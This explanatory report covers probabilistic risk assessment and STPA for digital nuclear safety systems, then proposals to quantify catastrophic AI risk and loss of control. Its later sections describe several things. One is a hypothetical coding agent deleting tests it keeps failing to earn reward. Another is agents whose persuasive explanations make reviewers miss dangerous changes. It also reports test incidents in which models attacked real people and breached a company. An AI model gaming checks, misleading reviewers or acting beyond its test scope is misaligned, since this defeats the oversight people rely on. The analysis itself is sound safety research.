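STPA can reveal causes that a PRA omits, and a PRA supplies the frequencies that Leveson's rankings lack, so engineers have tried using them together. The nuclear industry has done much of this work because it is replacing ageing analogue controls with digital ones. Engineers can use a PRA to rank an STPA's findings, add those findings to a PRA to make it more complete, or report the two results separately.

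### Ranking unsafe control actions with a PRA

After testing several hazard analysis methods, EPRI sponsored HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems), which joins STPA to fault trees. Engineers first use the first three steps of STPA to list unsafe control actions. They then obtain or draw a fault tree, connect the unsafe control actions to it, and use the PRA to set a risk reduction target for each one. The draft *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, defines this target as the reduction needed to keep the risk tolerable.

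The hypothetical tank shows how such a target could work. Suppose one program starts both emergency cooling pumps. If it never sent the start command, the tank would burst about 1,000 times per million years. An owner who accepts ten bursts in that time needs controls that cut the risk by a factor of about 100. An unsafe control action that barely changes the number of bursts would need much weaker controls.

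A companion method, the Digital Reliability Analysis Methodology (DRAM), covers the last step of STPA. Engineers look for the loss scenarios behind each unsafe control action and choose controls for them, with stronger controls where the target is higher. But *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) points out that experts score these controls from experience and belief, and that it is hard to calculate how much the controls improve reliability. The tank's owner would have controls that experts consider strong enough for a 100-fold reduction, but no measurement showing that they achieve it.

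The ranking also can't be better than the PRA it is based on. Suppose an STPA of the Moerdijk plant had identified the danger of closing the route to the flare while the reactor was giving off gas. Everyone involved believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, so a PRA would have given the scenario almost no weight, and engineers who followed the ranking would have dealt with it last.

### Adding unsafe control actions to a fault tree

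Idaho National Laboratory's framework goes further and produces a failure probability. In its first stage, called RESHA (redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis), analysts build a fault tree that contains both hardware failures and unsafe control actions. Zhang, Shorthill and colleagues describe this step in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2022).

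The analysts first gather the design documents and draw a fault tree for the hardware. They then draw the control structure one layer of redundancy at a time. An ordinary STPA diagram doesn't show redundant parts explicitly, so an analyst could overlook a fault that those parts share.

The analysts use this diagram to list the unsafe control actions, then add the relevant ones to the tree as software failures. For example, a tree for failed cooling would include "the program does not send the start command" but not "the program sends the command when it is not needed". They also add an event for each group of identical parts that could fail together.

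Next, the analysts look for the smallest combinations of events that would make the system fail. In the tank example, a program that starts neither pump would be enough to make emergency cooling fail, so the program is a single point of failure, like the shared cooling valve. Finally, they use STPA's loss scenarios to find what could cause the most critical failures and how to prevent them. None of these steps requires a probability, so a design team could stop here and still have a more complete fault tree than before.

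Zhang and colleagues produced a numerical estimate for a representative digital system that shuts down a reactor. The system has four redundant divisions. In each one, bistable processors compare sensor readings with a limit and send a shutdown signal when a reading crosses it.

| Event | Probability per million demands |
|---|---|
| Software of a bistable processor fails alone | 155 |
| Software of all bistable processors in one division fails together | 23 |
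| Software of all bistable processors in all divisions fails together | 8.5 |
| Whole digital shutdown system fails | 1.3 |
| Older analogue shutdown system fails | 4.3 |

When they put the digital system into a PRA of a typical plant, the calculated frequency of core damage after a general disturbance fell by 40%, from 1.07 to 0.64 per million reactor-years. They write that the digital system's failure probability is about 50% of the analogue system's, but their figures give about 30%. The analogue system's fault tree included earthquakes, operator errors and failures during maintenance. If the digital system's tree leaves any of these out, part of the calculated improvement comes from the difference between the trees.

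### Software estimates from developers' mistakes

The software figures come from BAHAMAS, a method Idaho's analysts use when they have few test results. They assume that every software failure starts with a human mistake during development, such as a coding error or a wrong requirement. They trace the loss scenarios back to these mistakes and estimate the probability of each with human reliability analysis. They then combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to get the probability *F* that the program contains faults.

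The analysts still have to convert *F* into a probability of failure. They assume that the two are proportional, and they get the ratio from a similar program with an operating record:

P(new program fails) = P(similar program fails) × F(new) / F(similar)

Suppose that the similar program fails once in 10,000 demands, and that the network estimates a 20% chance that it contains faults and a 10% chance that the new program does. The new program's failure probability is then 0.0001 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.00005. If the analysts had mistakenly doubled both values of *F*, the answer would be the same, which is an advantage because estimates of human error are often far off. But the answer comes largely from the similar program's record, so its accuracy depends on how closely the two programs resemble each other.

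Zhang and colleagues found that software contributed little to the failure probability of the shutdown system. The main contributor was a mechanical failure of the control rods from a shared cause. But the result for software depends on how often identical programs fail together, and their figures assume that all four divisions fail together in about 4.5% of the bistable processors' software failures. In a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Liu and Ma write that analysts often treat identical redundant software as completely dependent, which makes sense if every copy receives the same inputs. On that assumption, all the divisions would fail together 187 times per million demands rather than 8.5. The system's total failure probability would rise by less. It is already below 8.5 per million, so the tree must contain some other way of shutting the reactor down.

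An industry pilot study made a more cautious assumption and reached a different conclusion about software. Rolland and Schneider (2022), in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, modelled a digital system that starts a nuclear plant's emergency diesel generators and connects equipment to them in the right order. They did not use STPA, and they represented all software failures by one event that disables the whole system, with a probability based on the system's safety integrity level. In their model, software contributed significantly to the system's risk. The two studies examined different systems, so both results could be right, but an analyst's assumption about how far a software failure spreads can determine whether software appears to be a significant source of risk.

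### Software estimates from test defects

Idaho's analysts can use ORCAS (Orthogonal-defect Classification for Assessing Software Reliability) where test records exist. Chen and colleagues tried it on a pressure and temperature sensor for drones. Testers had run 10,687 tests on three functions of the sensor's software and found eight defects.

The researchers sorted the defects by type. Six were missing checks, such as a failure to reject a negative buffer size, and two were faulty algorithms. They adapted the STPA categories for a sensor, whose reading can be missing, unneeded, mistimed or wrong. To connect the defect types with these categories, they counted how often each type had led to each kind of error in 402 defect reports from open-source projects (three databases, an operating system and a driver-assistance program).

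Nobody had recorded how long the tests took, so Chen and colleagues assumed one hour each:

8 defects / 10,687 hours ≈ 0.00075 per hour

The estimate excludes the share of failures linked to unneeded readings, because the drone always needs a reading. The remaining rate is about 0.00059 failures per hour, or one failure every 1,700 hours.

The numbers of defects and tests are data, but the hour of use that each test represents is an assumption, and the estimated time between failures is directly proportional to it. If each test represented one minute of use, the same eight defects would give a failure about every 28 hours. Testers also try extreme inputs on purpose, so the tests don't follow the sensor's operational profile.

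The method also gives little weight to dangerous requirements, because a program that implements them correctly adds no defects to the count. BAHAMAS does allow for mistakes in the requirements.

The sensor had flown for over 10,000 hours, and the estimate implies about six failures in that time. Chen and colleagues do not report how many occurred, though that number would have been a rough but direct check on the estimate.

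### Bayesian networks and hybrid causal logic

BAHAMAS uses its Bayesian network to calculate a probability, which analysts then copy into a fault tree. In hybrid causal logic, the network stays connected to the rest of the PRA. Analysts use event trees for the course of an accident, fault trees for the equipment, and a Bayesian network for conditions such as weather, workload or management that can affect several events at once. An STPA can supply the network's structure, with unsafe control actions as the outcomes and the causes identified in the loss scenarios as the factors that lead to them.

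In a hypothetical example, the unsafe control action is an unmanned ferry holding its course when a small boat is ahead. A collision follows if the automatic lookout misses the boat and a remote operator also fails to intervene. Fog, which is present on 5% of crossings, appears in the loss scenarios for both failures.

| | In fog | In clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Lookout misses the boat | 0.2 | 0.001 |
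| Operator fails to intervene | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Whenever a boat is ahead, the chance of a collision is:

P(collision) = 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.005

Multiplying the average failure probabilities of the lookout (0.011) and the operator (0.044) would give about 0.0005, which is ten times too low. The network also lets the ferry's owner update the risk estimate with current information. If the harbour reports fog, the chance of a collision rises to 0.1, and the owner can cancel the crossing. A fault tree with fixed probabilities would give the same estimate in all weather.

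The calculation covers only the conditions included in the network. If glare from a low sun also blinds both the lookout and the operator but is missing from the network, the result will again be too low.

### From an unsafe control action to a probability

A small, complete example uses Leveson's pair of relief valves, with a computer between the operator and the valves. The unsafe control action is that the operator does not open the backup valve in time when the pressure is too high and the first valve is shut. The four loss scenarios below are based on her slides. The figures are invented, and some come from earlier versions of the example.

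| Loss scenario | Chance of an explosion each time the pressure rises too high | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge reads low, so the operator opens neither valve | 0.0002 | Data on gauges |
| The first valve sticks, but the screen shows it as open | 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 | Data on valves and on 200 similar panels; judgement that the new panel resembles them |
| The first valve sticks, and the operator is too busy to notice | 0.01 × 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0002 | Data on valves; human reliability model for the operator |
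| The first valve sticks, and the backup opens too late | 0.01 × unknown | Data on valves; no estimate for the delay |

The chance that both valves stick adds about 0.0001. The total is about 0.0008, eight times what the original PRA would have given, and most of it comes from scenarios that the PRA left out. These omissions are the best argument for using STPA to complete a PRA. The gauge is especially important because it can defeat both valves at once.

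The last row is the weak point, because leaving it out of the sum amounts to counting it as zero. If the backup always opens too late, the chance of an explosion is about 0.01. Someone who sees only the figure of 0.0008 can't tell that the real figure could be 13 times as high.

### Leveson's objection to adding numbers

In her 2024 slides, Leveson tells engineers who want a risk number that they cannot "just add quantification to STPA scenarios". The table shows that analysts can attach numbers to some scenarios and that these numbers can be useful, so her objection is too strong as a general rule. It is more convincing as a warning about what converting scenarios into numbers leaves out.

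Timing is the clearest loss. Suppose a vessel explodes 60 seconds after its pressure passes the limit. The operator takes 40 seconds to realise that the first valve has not opened, the command takes 10 seconds to reach the backup, and the backup takes 15 seconds to open. Each part may meet its specification, but the backup opens five seconds too late. An analyst can add the event "backup opens too late" to a fault tree, but needs a timeline or a simulation to work out whether it will happen. If the backup is always late, Leveson's rule about fixing known flaws applies.

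Feedback is also hard to represent in an ordinary fault tree. In another of Leveson's unsafe control actions, the operator closes the backup valve while the pressure is still too high, believing it has fallen. The operator might notice the mistake and reopen the valve, or might not have time. An ordinary fault tree includes only whether the valve was open when it needed to be.

Liu and Ma review earlier research for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that found similar limits. Analysts studied a digital system that controls the supply of water to a nuclear plant. Traditional PRA methods dealt adequately with hardware failures but not with software timing errors or interactions between components. Markov models, which list a system's possible states and the probability of moving from one to another, captured these better. The use of fault trees, rather than probability itself, therefore caused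 the loss of timing information. But Markov models required a great deal of computation for larger systems, and the analysts had too little data on software failures to produce accurate results.

Interactions between working parts are easier to preserve in the conversion, as long as analysts include events that are not failures. The misleading screen in the second row of the table works as its programmers intended, but it still contributes to the total. Leveson's complaint that a fault tree gives analysts no particular reason to look for such a flaw also no longer applies once an STPA has found it.

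### Reporting the two results side by side

In the valve example, an analyst could report a probability of about 0.0008 from the scenarios with estimates and list the timing scenario that nobody has been able to quantify separately, so that readers can see what the probability leaves out. This would supplement STAMP, as Bjerga, Aven and Zio recommend, without requiring a probability for every finding. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 already make a similar separation between random and systematic failures.

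Chen and colleagues came close to this with the drone sensor. Along with the failure rate, they reported that the tests directly covered five of the software's ten main requirements, indirectly covered four and missed one. They warned that the failure rate might seem acceptable even though the untested parts could contain more defects.

The partial total is more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one. If the limit for the two valves is 0.0005, the design fails regardless of the timing, provided the other inputs are right. If the limit is 0.001, the partial total is within it, but engineers must still deal with the delay before anyone can approve the design.

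### Validation and regulatory acceptance

Regulators have to decide separately whether to accept STPA for finding hazards and whether to accept probabilities derived from it. The NRC sponsored research to help its staff evaluate applicants' STPA-based hazard analyses. The probabilities have been less readily accepted. Liu and Ma objected to using the Idaho work in licensing because it relied on assumed data, including a hypothetical range for the share of failures with a common cause. Their study is not NRC policy.

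Draft guidance from NEI would let applicants use the results of HAZCADS and DRAM to justify how they protect nuclear plants against shared software faults. Plants have traditionally relied on independent backup systems of a different design, but NEI argues that these add cost and complexity and do not cover every source of shared failure. The alternative would fall under a newer NRC policy that allows applicants to use risk information.

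NEI asked the NRC to review and endorse the guidance. After a closed meeting in January 2024, the NRC refused to keep the 2023 draft confidential, and in March it released NEI's *Request to Return and Replace Nuclear Energy Institute Technical Report NEI 20-07* (2024).

The draft describes HAZCADS as effective at identifying the most likely and credible common-cause failures. It also supports the general use of risk information by citing a tenfold fall in the average core damage frequency of American plants between 1992 and 2020. That frequency is calculated using PRAs, so the fall cannot show that PRAs are accurate, and it does not test HAZCADS.

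The Idaho researchers acknowledge that they have validated little of their work. Bao, Shorthill and colleagues (2022) state in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment* that their analyses demonstrate the framework and do not evaluate actual systems, because they had very limited design information and test data. Zhang and colleagues left verifying RESHA and BAHAMAS and calculating uncertainty ranges to future work. In June 2026, Liu and Ma reported that their study's technical reviewers had recommended developing better guidance for PRAs of digital systems, perhaps with the help of pilot applications.

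A direct test would be to estimate the failure probabilities of many digital systems before they enter service and then count their failures. With the Idaho figure of 187 software failures per million demands, analysts would expect one failure in about 5,300 demands. They would need to combine demand records from many similar systems, and plants do not yet keep these records for software.

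## Proposals to put numbers on catastrophic AI risk

People who want artificial intelligence companies to quantify catastrophic risk often cite nuclear power and aviation. They are concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which might help criminals attack computer networks or help terrorists make biological weapons. Some researchers also fear that a future model could escape human control. The proposals ask companies to estimate the probability and severity of these harms, and usually to compare the result with a limit set in advance.

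### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. For example, a regulator might rule that releasing a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards or holds it back. A model that can find flaws in banking software has the same capability whether the company offers it to everyone or to 50 vetted security firms, but the risk is very different.

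Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk limit expressed in deaths or dollars lets a company treat different dangers consistently. If it sets separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, it may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable.

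They do not want companies to decide whether to release a model based on a risk estimate alone. They consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and worry that a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. For now, they recommend choosing a risk threshold, modelling how a capability could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold where the estimated risk would become too high. Youngblood and Dezfuli suggested a similar approach for PRA, starting from a target and working back to what each part must achieve.

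SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, wants companies to state their risk tolerance. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), its researchers warn that without one, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards become less adequate. Many companies instead assess "marginal risk", the difference from some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they choose different baselines. A company that compares each model only with the one before can miss a large total increase. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6.

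### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark says in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that companies "have to calculate the percentage" chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI, one that surpasses people in every respect. He hopes that if several companies reached similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on global safety rules.

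Tegmark and three of his students named this probability the Compton constant. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, said in 1959 that he had approved the first nuclear test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and his students give Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000, 90 times higher, and call the story apocryphal. The story is a poor precedent for careful calculation, but the proposal does not depend on it.

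The constant, *p*, covers a single attempt to keep a powerful AI under the supervision of weaker systems. If there are *n* attempts and the outcomes are independent, then:

P(control kept throughout) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure and there is one attempt a month, the chance of keeping control for ten years is about 30%. Raising that to 99% would require a failure chance of about 1 in 12,000 per attempt. A company that reports the constant therefore also needs to say how often it expects to take the risk.

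Tegmark says he calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. His paper with his students defines the Compton constant as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, but leaves estimating it in more realistic settings to future work. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about the actual danger.

### What laws and codes require

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, so a company could keep its promise without estimating a probability.

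The European Commission published the European Union's code of practice in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they may do so in words, for example by rating a risk "moderate" or calling its probability "unlikely" and its impact "high". They may also give ranges in percentages and euros.

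The code then requires them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and may add risk estimates to the definition. They must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests missing some of a model's abilities or users getting around its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, they cannot proceed until they have reduced it.

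CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as comparing risk estimates with predefined tiers. The comparison is difficult if the estimate is "unlikely, high impact" and the tier is "can attack a company's network without human help", because the two have no common unit. A company can therefore follow the code without giving a number for how much risk it accepts.

The code is also voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

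A company that gives a probability of harm also has to specify what it covers, such as one interaction or a year of use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can seem safe per interaction and dangerous per year. If one conversation in 10 million leads to serious harm, a billion conversations a year would lead to about 100 such harms.

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition quantifies severity but not probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which argues for thresholds based on measurable probabilities, interprets SB 53 as requiring developers to specify measurable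 thresholds for catastrophic risk. But measurable thresholds need not be probabilities, as the EU's capability tiers show.

The position had changed little by September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* described existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. One common phrase is "meaningful uplift", which means that a model significantly helps someone make a biological weapon. The concern is real, but regulators can't enforce the phrase consistently without a number. Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, also want clear and verifiable thresholds for universally unacceptable risks.

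### How SaferAI estimates ransomware damage

SaferAI has published both a method for producing such numbers and a worked example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, which draws on event trees, fault trees and Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind:

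expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

In one scenario, criminal gangs break into small and medium-sized businesses, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The researchers first estimated the damage the gangs would do without AI, using industry reports, police data and an expert reviewer. They assumed ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year. An attack succeeds only if the gang completes every step, and the probability of each step is conditional on the success of the previous one.

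| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Find the valuable data | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect the data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% |

Multiplied together, these give a success probability of 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so:

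10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The next stage links these inputs to AI test scores. The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and every easier one. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

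This scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. They fitted a distribution to each answer and drew 100,000 sets of values to see how the uncertainties combined. The simulated experts' answers gave these results for the ransomware scenario:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
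|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first range spans a factor of about 200. Its most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million estimated without AI. The earlier figure is the product of single best guesses, whereas the later one is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so their similarity does not show that AI made no difference.

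The human and simulated experts also disagreed, which adds to the uncertainty. The human experts, who assessed only this scenario, expected much larger increases in damage, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 reduced the expected damage. That reduction is partly an artifact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst outcomes.

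Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that critics could say which inputs they reject and why. For example, someone who thinks antivirus software stops far more than half of malicious code can change the 50% estimate and recalculate the total. The predictions can also be checked against what happens. If a model's makers predict a tenfold rise in damage and none occurs, they have to explain why.

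A regulator could also start with a limit on damage and work back to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. If AI were allowed to add at most $50 million a year to the expected damage in this scenario, and the number of attacks and the cost of each stayed the same, the success probability could rise from 6.4% to about 9.5% before reaching that limit. The capability threshold would then be the benchmark score at which experts expect the probability to reach 9.5%. If the limit were instead $500 million in total damage, the most likely value in both rows of the table would be acceptable but the 95th percentile would not, so the regulator would also have to decide how cautious to be.

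### From common crimes to catastrophes

Ransomware damage of $2.9 billion spread over thousands of attacks would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, which counts property damage from a single incident. The risk of a catastrophe is harder to estimate than ransomware damage because there are few or no past cases to learn from.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted PRA to such risks in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors look for hazards, trace the paths from each hazard to harm, and record the reasoning behind their estimates. As Murray and colleagues describe the approach, it suggests this formula for a harmful scenario:

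P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Assessors choose from broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. If they put the first factor between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third between 0.001 and 0.01, the product lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Estimates this broad can still distinguish a remote danger from an urgent one, but not the risks of two similar models.

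Anterola and colleagues tried to translate companies' thresholds into expected harm. For each path an attacker could take, they subtracted the harm without AI from the harm with it. They added up these differences, then adjusted for how the company releases the model. In an example with invented figures, a model that adds $1 billion of expected damage when anyone can use it online might add $100 million if only approved customers can use it, and $3 billion if anyone can download and modify it.

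For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so a limit based on reported losses would be far too low. Many of the other inputs are illustrative values that they chose themselves. For biological weapons, they find the evidence too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a break in the rate of progress instead of estimating harm.

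### What companies publish instead

Anterola and colleagues also compared the cyber thresholds in the published policies of three leading companies.

| Company and policy | What triggers stronger safeguards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Capability |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Capability |
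| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Harm |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold, although the company still tests for the capability | None |

A model could cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, but the company does not specify how much harm counts as severe. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders find it hard to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

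The EU's code also allows companies to rate risk in words. Suppose a company rates the risk of dangerous behaviour from a new model as low, and reports that the model broke the rules of a test environment in 2% of scenarios, compared with 20% for its predecessor. These measured frequencies would show a large improvement in test behaviour, but neither they nor the word "low" would give the probability of serious harm in use.

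Advocates of numerical estimates object that nobody can compare ratings such as "low" between companies or add them up. One company might call a yearly risk of 1 in 100 low, while another reserves the word for 1 in 10,000. Suppose ten models each have a low risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. If "low" means 1 in 10,000, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000, but if it means 1 in 100, the combined risk is almost 10%.

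A public limit raises the same difficulty. If a government capped each model's yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, a model rated "low" might just meet the limit or exceed it a hundredfold. A company could reply that it has no good basis for choosing between those figures. Advocates would then want it to publish the whole range, because a regulator who reads "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" knows the company hasn't shown that its model meets the limit.

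## Systems-theoretic objections to numerical limits on AI risk

Researchers who apply STPA to AI mostly do not oppose risk numbers, and some also produce them. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, for example, worked on the organization's models of cyberattack damage and co-wrote *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applies STPA to an AI company. Several objections to numerical limits are therefore extensions of Leveson's argument to AI rather than objections raised by researchers who use her method there.

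### What STPA researchers claim about numbers

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made an early case for system safety in AI in 2022. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to a system that warns of blood infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin injector, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that its steps carried over but needed adapting, for example because nobody can fully see how some models work. They object that analysts examine the training data or the model in isolation and miss hazards that arise between the parts. This objection applies equally to qualitative and numerical assessments.

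Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that might leak a company's code. Mylius thinks expert judgement expressed in words may be the most appropriate method when data are sparse and the harm could be severe, because quantitative methods can fail for unprecedented events. But Mylius also expects STPA's loss scenarios to improve the inputs to risk assessments. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA to classify the causes of losing control of an AI, and tests the idea on a very simple control system.

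Carlucci and colleagues make the clearest objection to numbers. They accept that SaferAI's method suits cyberattacks, which have decades of data and a standard breakdown into steps. But they argue that every stage of the method fails for loss of control, because there are no agreed steps, no catastrophe has happened yet, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are too immature. They decline to rank their own findings because estimates made from public documents would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". Their objection is limited to numbers without data, since they leave the ranking to somebody inside a company who has its incident records.

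### A model that works as trained

If a model causes harm while working exactly as its developers trained it, no part has failed, so there seems to be no failure rate to calculate. Mylius and Carlucci et al. both stress that harm can occur without a failure. The further conclusion that such harm has no rate extends Leveson's claim that design errors are not stochastic.

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment give the same reply as they do for software, that the rate of unsafe behavior can be estimated even when no component has failed. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a test that its program keeps failing, because it was rewarded for passing tests during training. If inspectors find this in 3 of 1,000 tasks, the estimated rate is 0.3% for tasks of that kind.

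The rate of harm is harder to measure because it also depends on the people around the model. Carlucci and colleagues describe reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code, and who then check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging it independently. With invented figures, suppose the agent makes a dangerous change once in 1,000 changes. A reviewer who sees only the code misses one dangerous change in ten, but a reviewer who also reads a plausible explanation misses half:

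0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

Researchers could measure both miss rates in an experiment, so the objection doesn't rule out a numerical estimate. It does apply to a company that tests only the model and then multiplies the result by a generic figure for human review.

### No accident record

STPA researchers make this objection themselves. A record without catastrophes also provides little reassurance. If the yearly risk were constant, three years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above 63% a year.

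Risk analysts can answer that PRA is meant for accidents that have not happened, and that they build its estimates from smaller events. Some such events have now occurred with AI. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) describes another incident that month, in which OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

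Analysts can count serious incidents, but they also have to judge what fraction would become catastrophes. Suppose a company has 20 serious incidents a year. If one in 10,000 would become a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.002. An expert who puts the figure at one in a million would get 0.00002 from the same count, which is 100 times lower.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting this ignorance separately. Lohn imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. "Belief" in a star is the share of sides known to have one, or 1/6. "Plausibility" is the share that could have one, or 4/6. A natural estimate of the probability, based on the visible sides alone, is 1/3.

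For AI, an expert would divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. Two experts can then give the same probability, C / (C + N), for very different reasons:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | 25% | 0.1% |
| Certain of no catastrophe | 75% | 0.3% |
| Ignorance | 0% | 99.6% |
| Probability | 25% | 25% |
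| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |

This is more informative than a single figure, but it makes a limit harder to apply. If a regulator sets the limit at 1%, the second expert's Belief is well below it and the Plausibility far above. As long as ignorance dominates, a limit on Belief would permit almost any model, and a limit on Plausibility would permit almost none.

### Estimates that go out of date

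Carlucci and colleagues argue that safeguards can fall behind the models they are meant to control. When a company upgrades the model inside a coding agent, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Other changes happen gradually, as staff grant more exceptions, remove alarms that have never detected a problem, and review more code in the same number of hours. These changes respond to the same pressures, so they can weaken several safeguards together, as happened at Bhopal.

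Applied to risk estimates, this becomes Leveson's argument about old data. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours a week to check 200 agent-written changes, or 30 minutes each. If the number of changes doubles every three months, after a year they will have 3,200 a week and less than two minutes for each. The reviewers' miss rate measured at the start would be useless by then. Companies may also have less evidence for a new estimate, since some testers told Axios they now get far less time to study a model before its release.

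An analyst can partly address this by stating the conditions under which an estimate holds, as Leveson suggested for every PRA. Carlucci and colleagues want companies to track how much code agents write relative to reviewers' capacity, and how long it takes to intervene after an alert. Those measurements would show when the conditions behind an estimate had changed.

An STPA also goes out of date when a new tool or team changes the control structure, but its constraints often stay valid longer than a probability estimate. After a model upgrade, it is still sensible to require that safeguards match the model's abilities, but an estimate that reviewers miss 10% of dangerous changes may no longer be accurate.

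### Numbers made to fit the limit

Koessler and colleagues worry that a strict limit would reward low estimates, and Leveson has a similar worry about pressure to show that a system is safe. The STPA papers on AI come closest to this concern with their warning about honest estimates made from poor data.

A company would not need to falsify anything obvious. Suppose it calculates risk by multiplying five judgements, and its honest answer is 1 in 1,000 when the limit is 1 in 10,000. Lowering each judgement by 37% would be enough to meet the limit:

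0.001 × 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.0001

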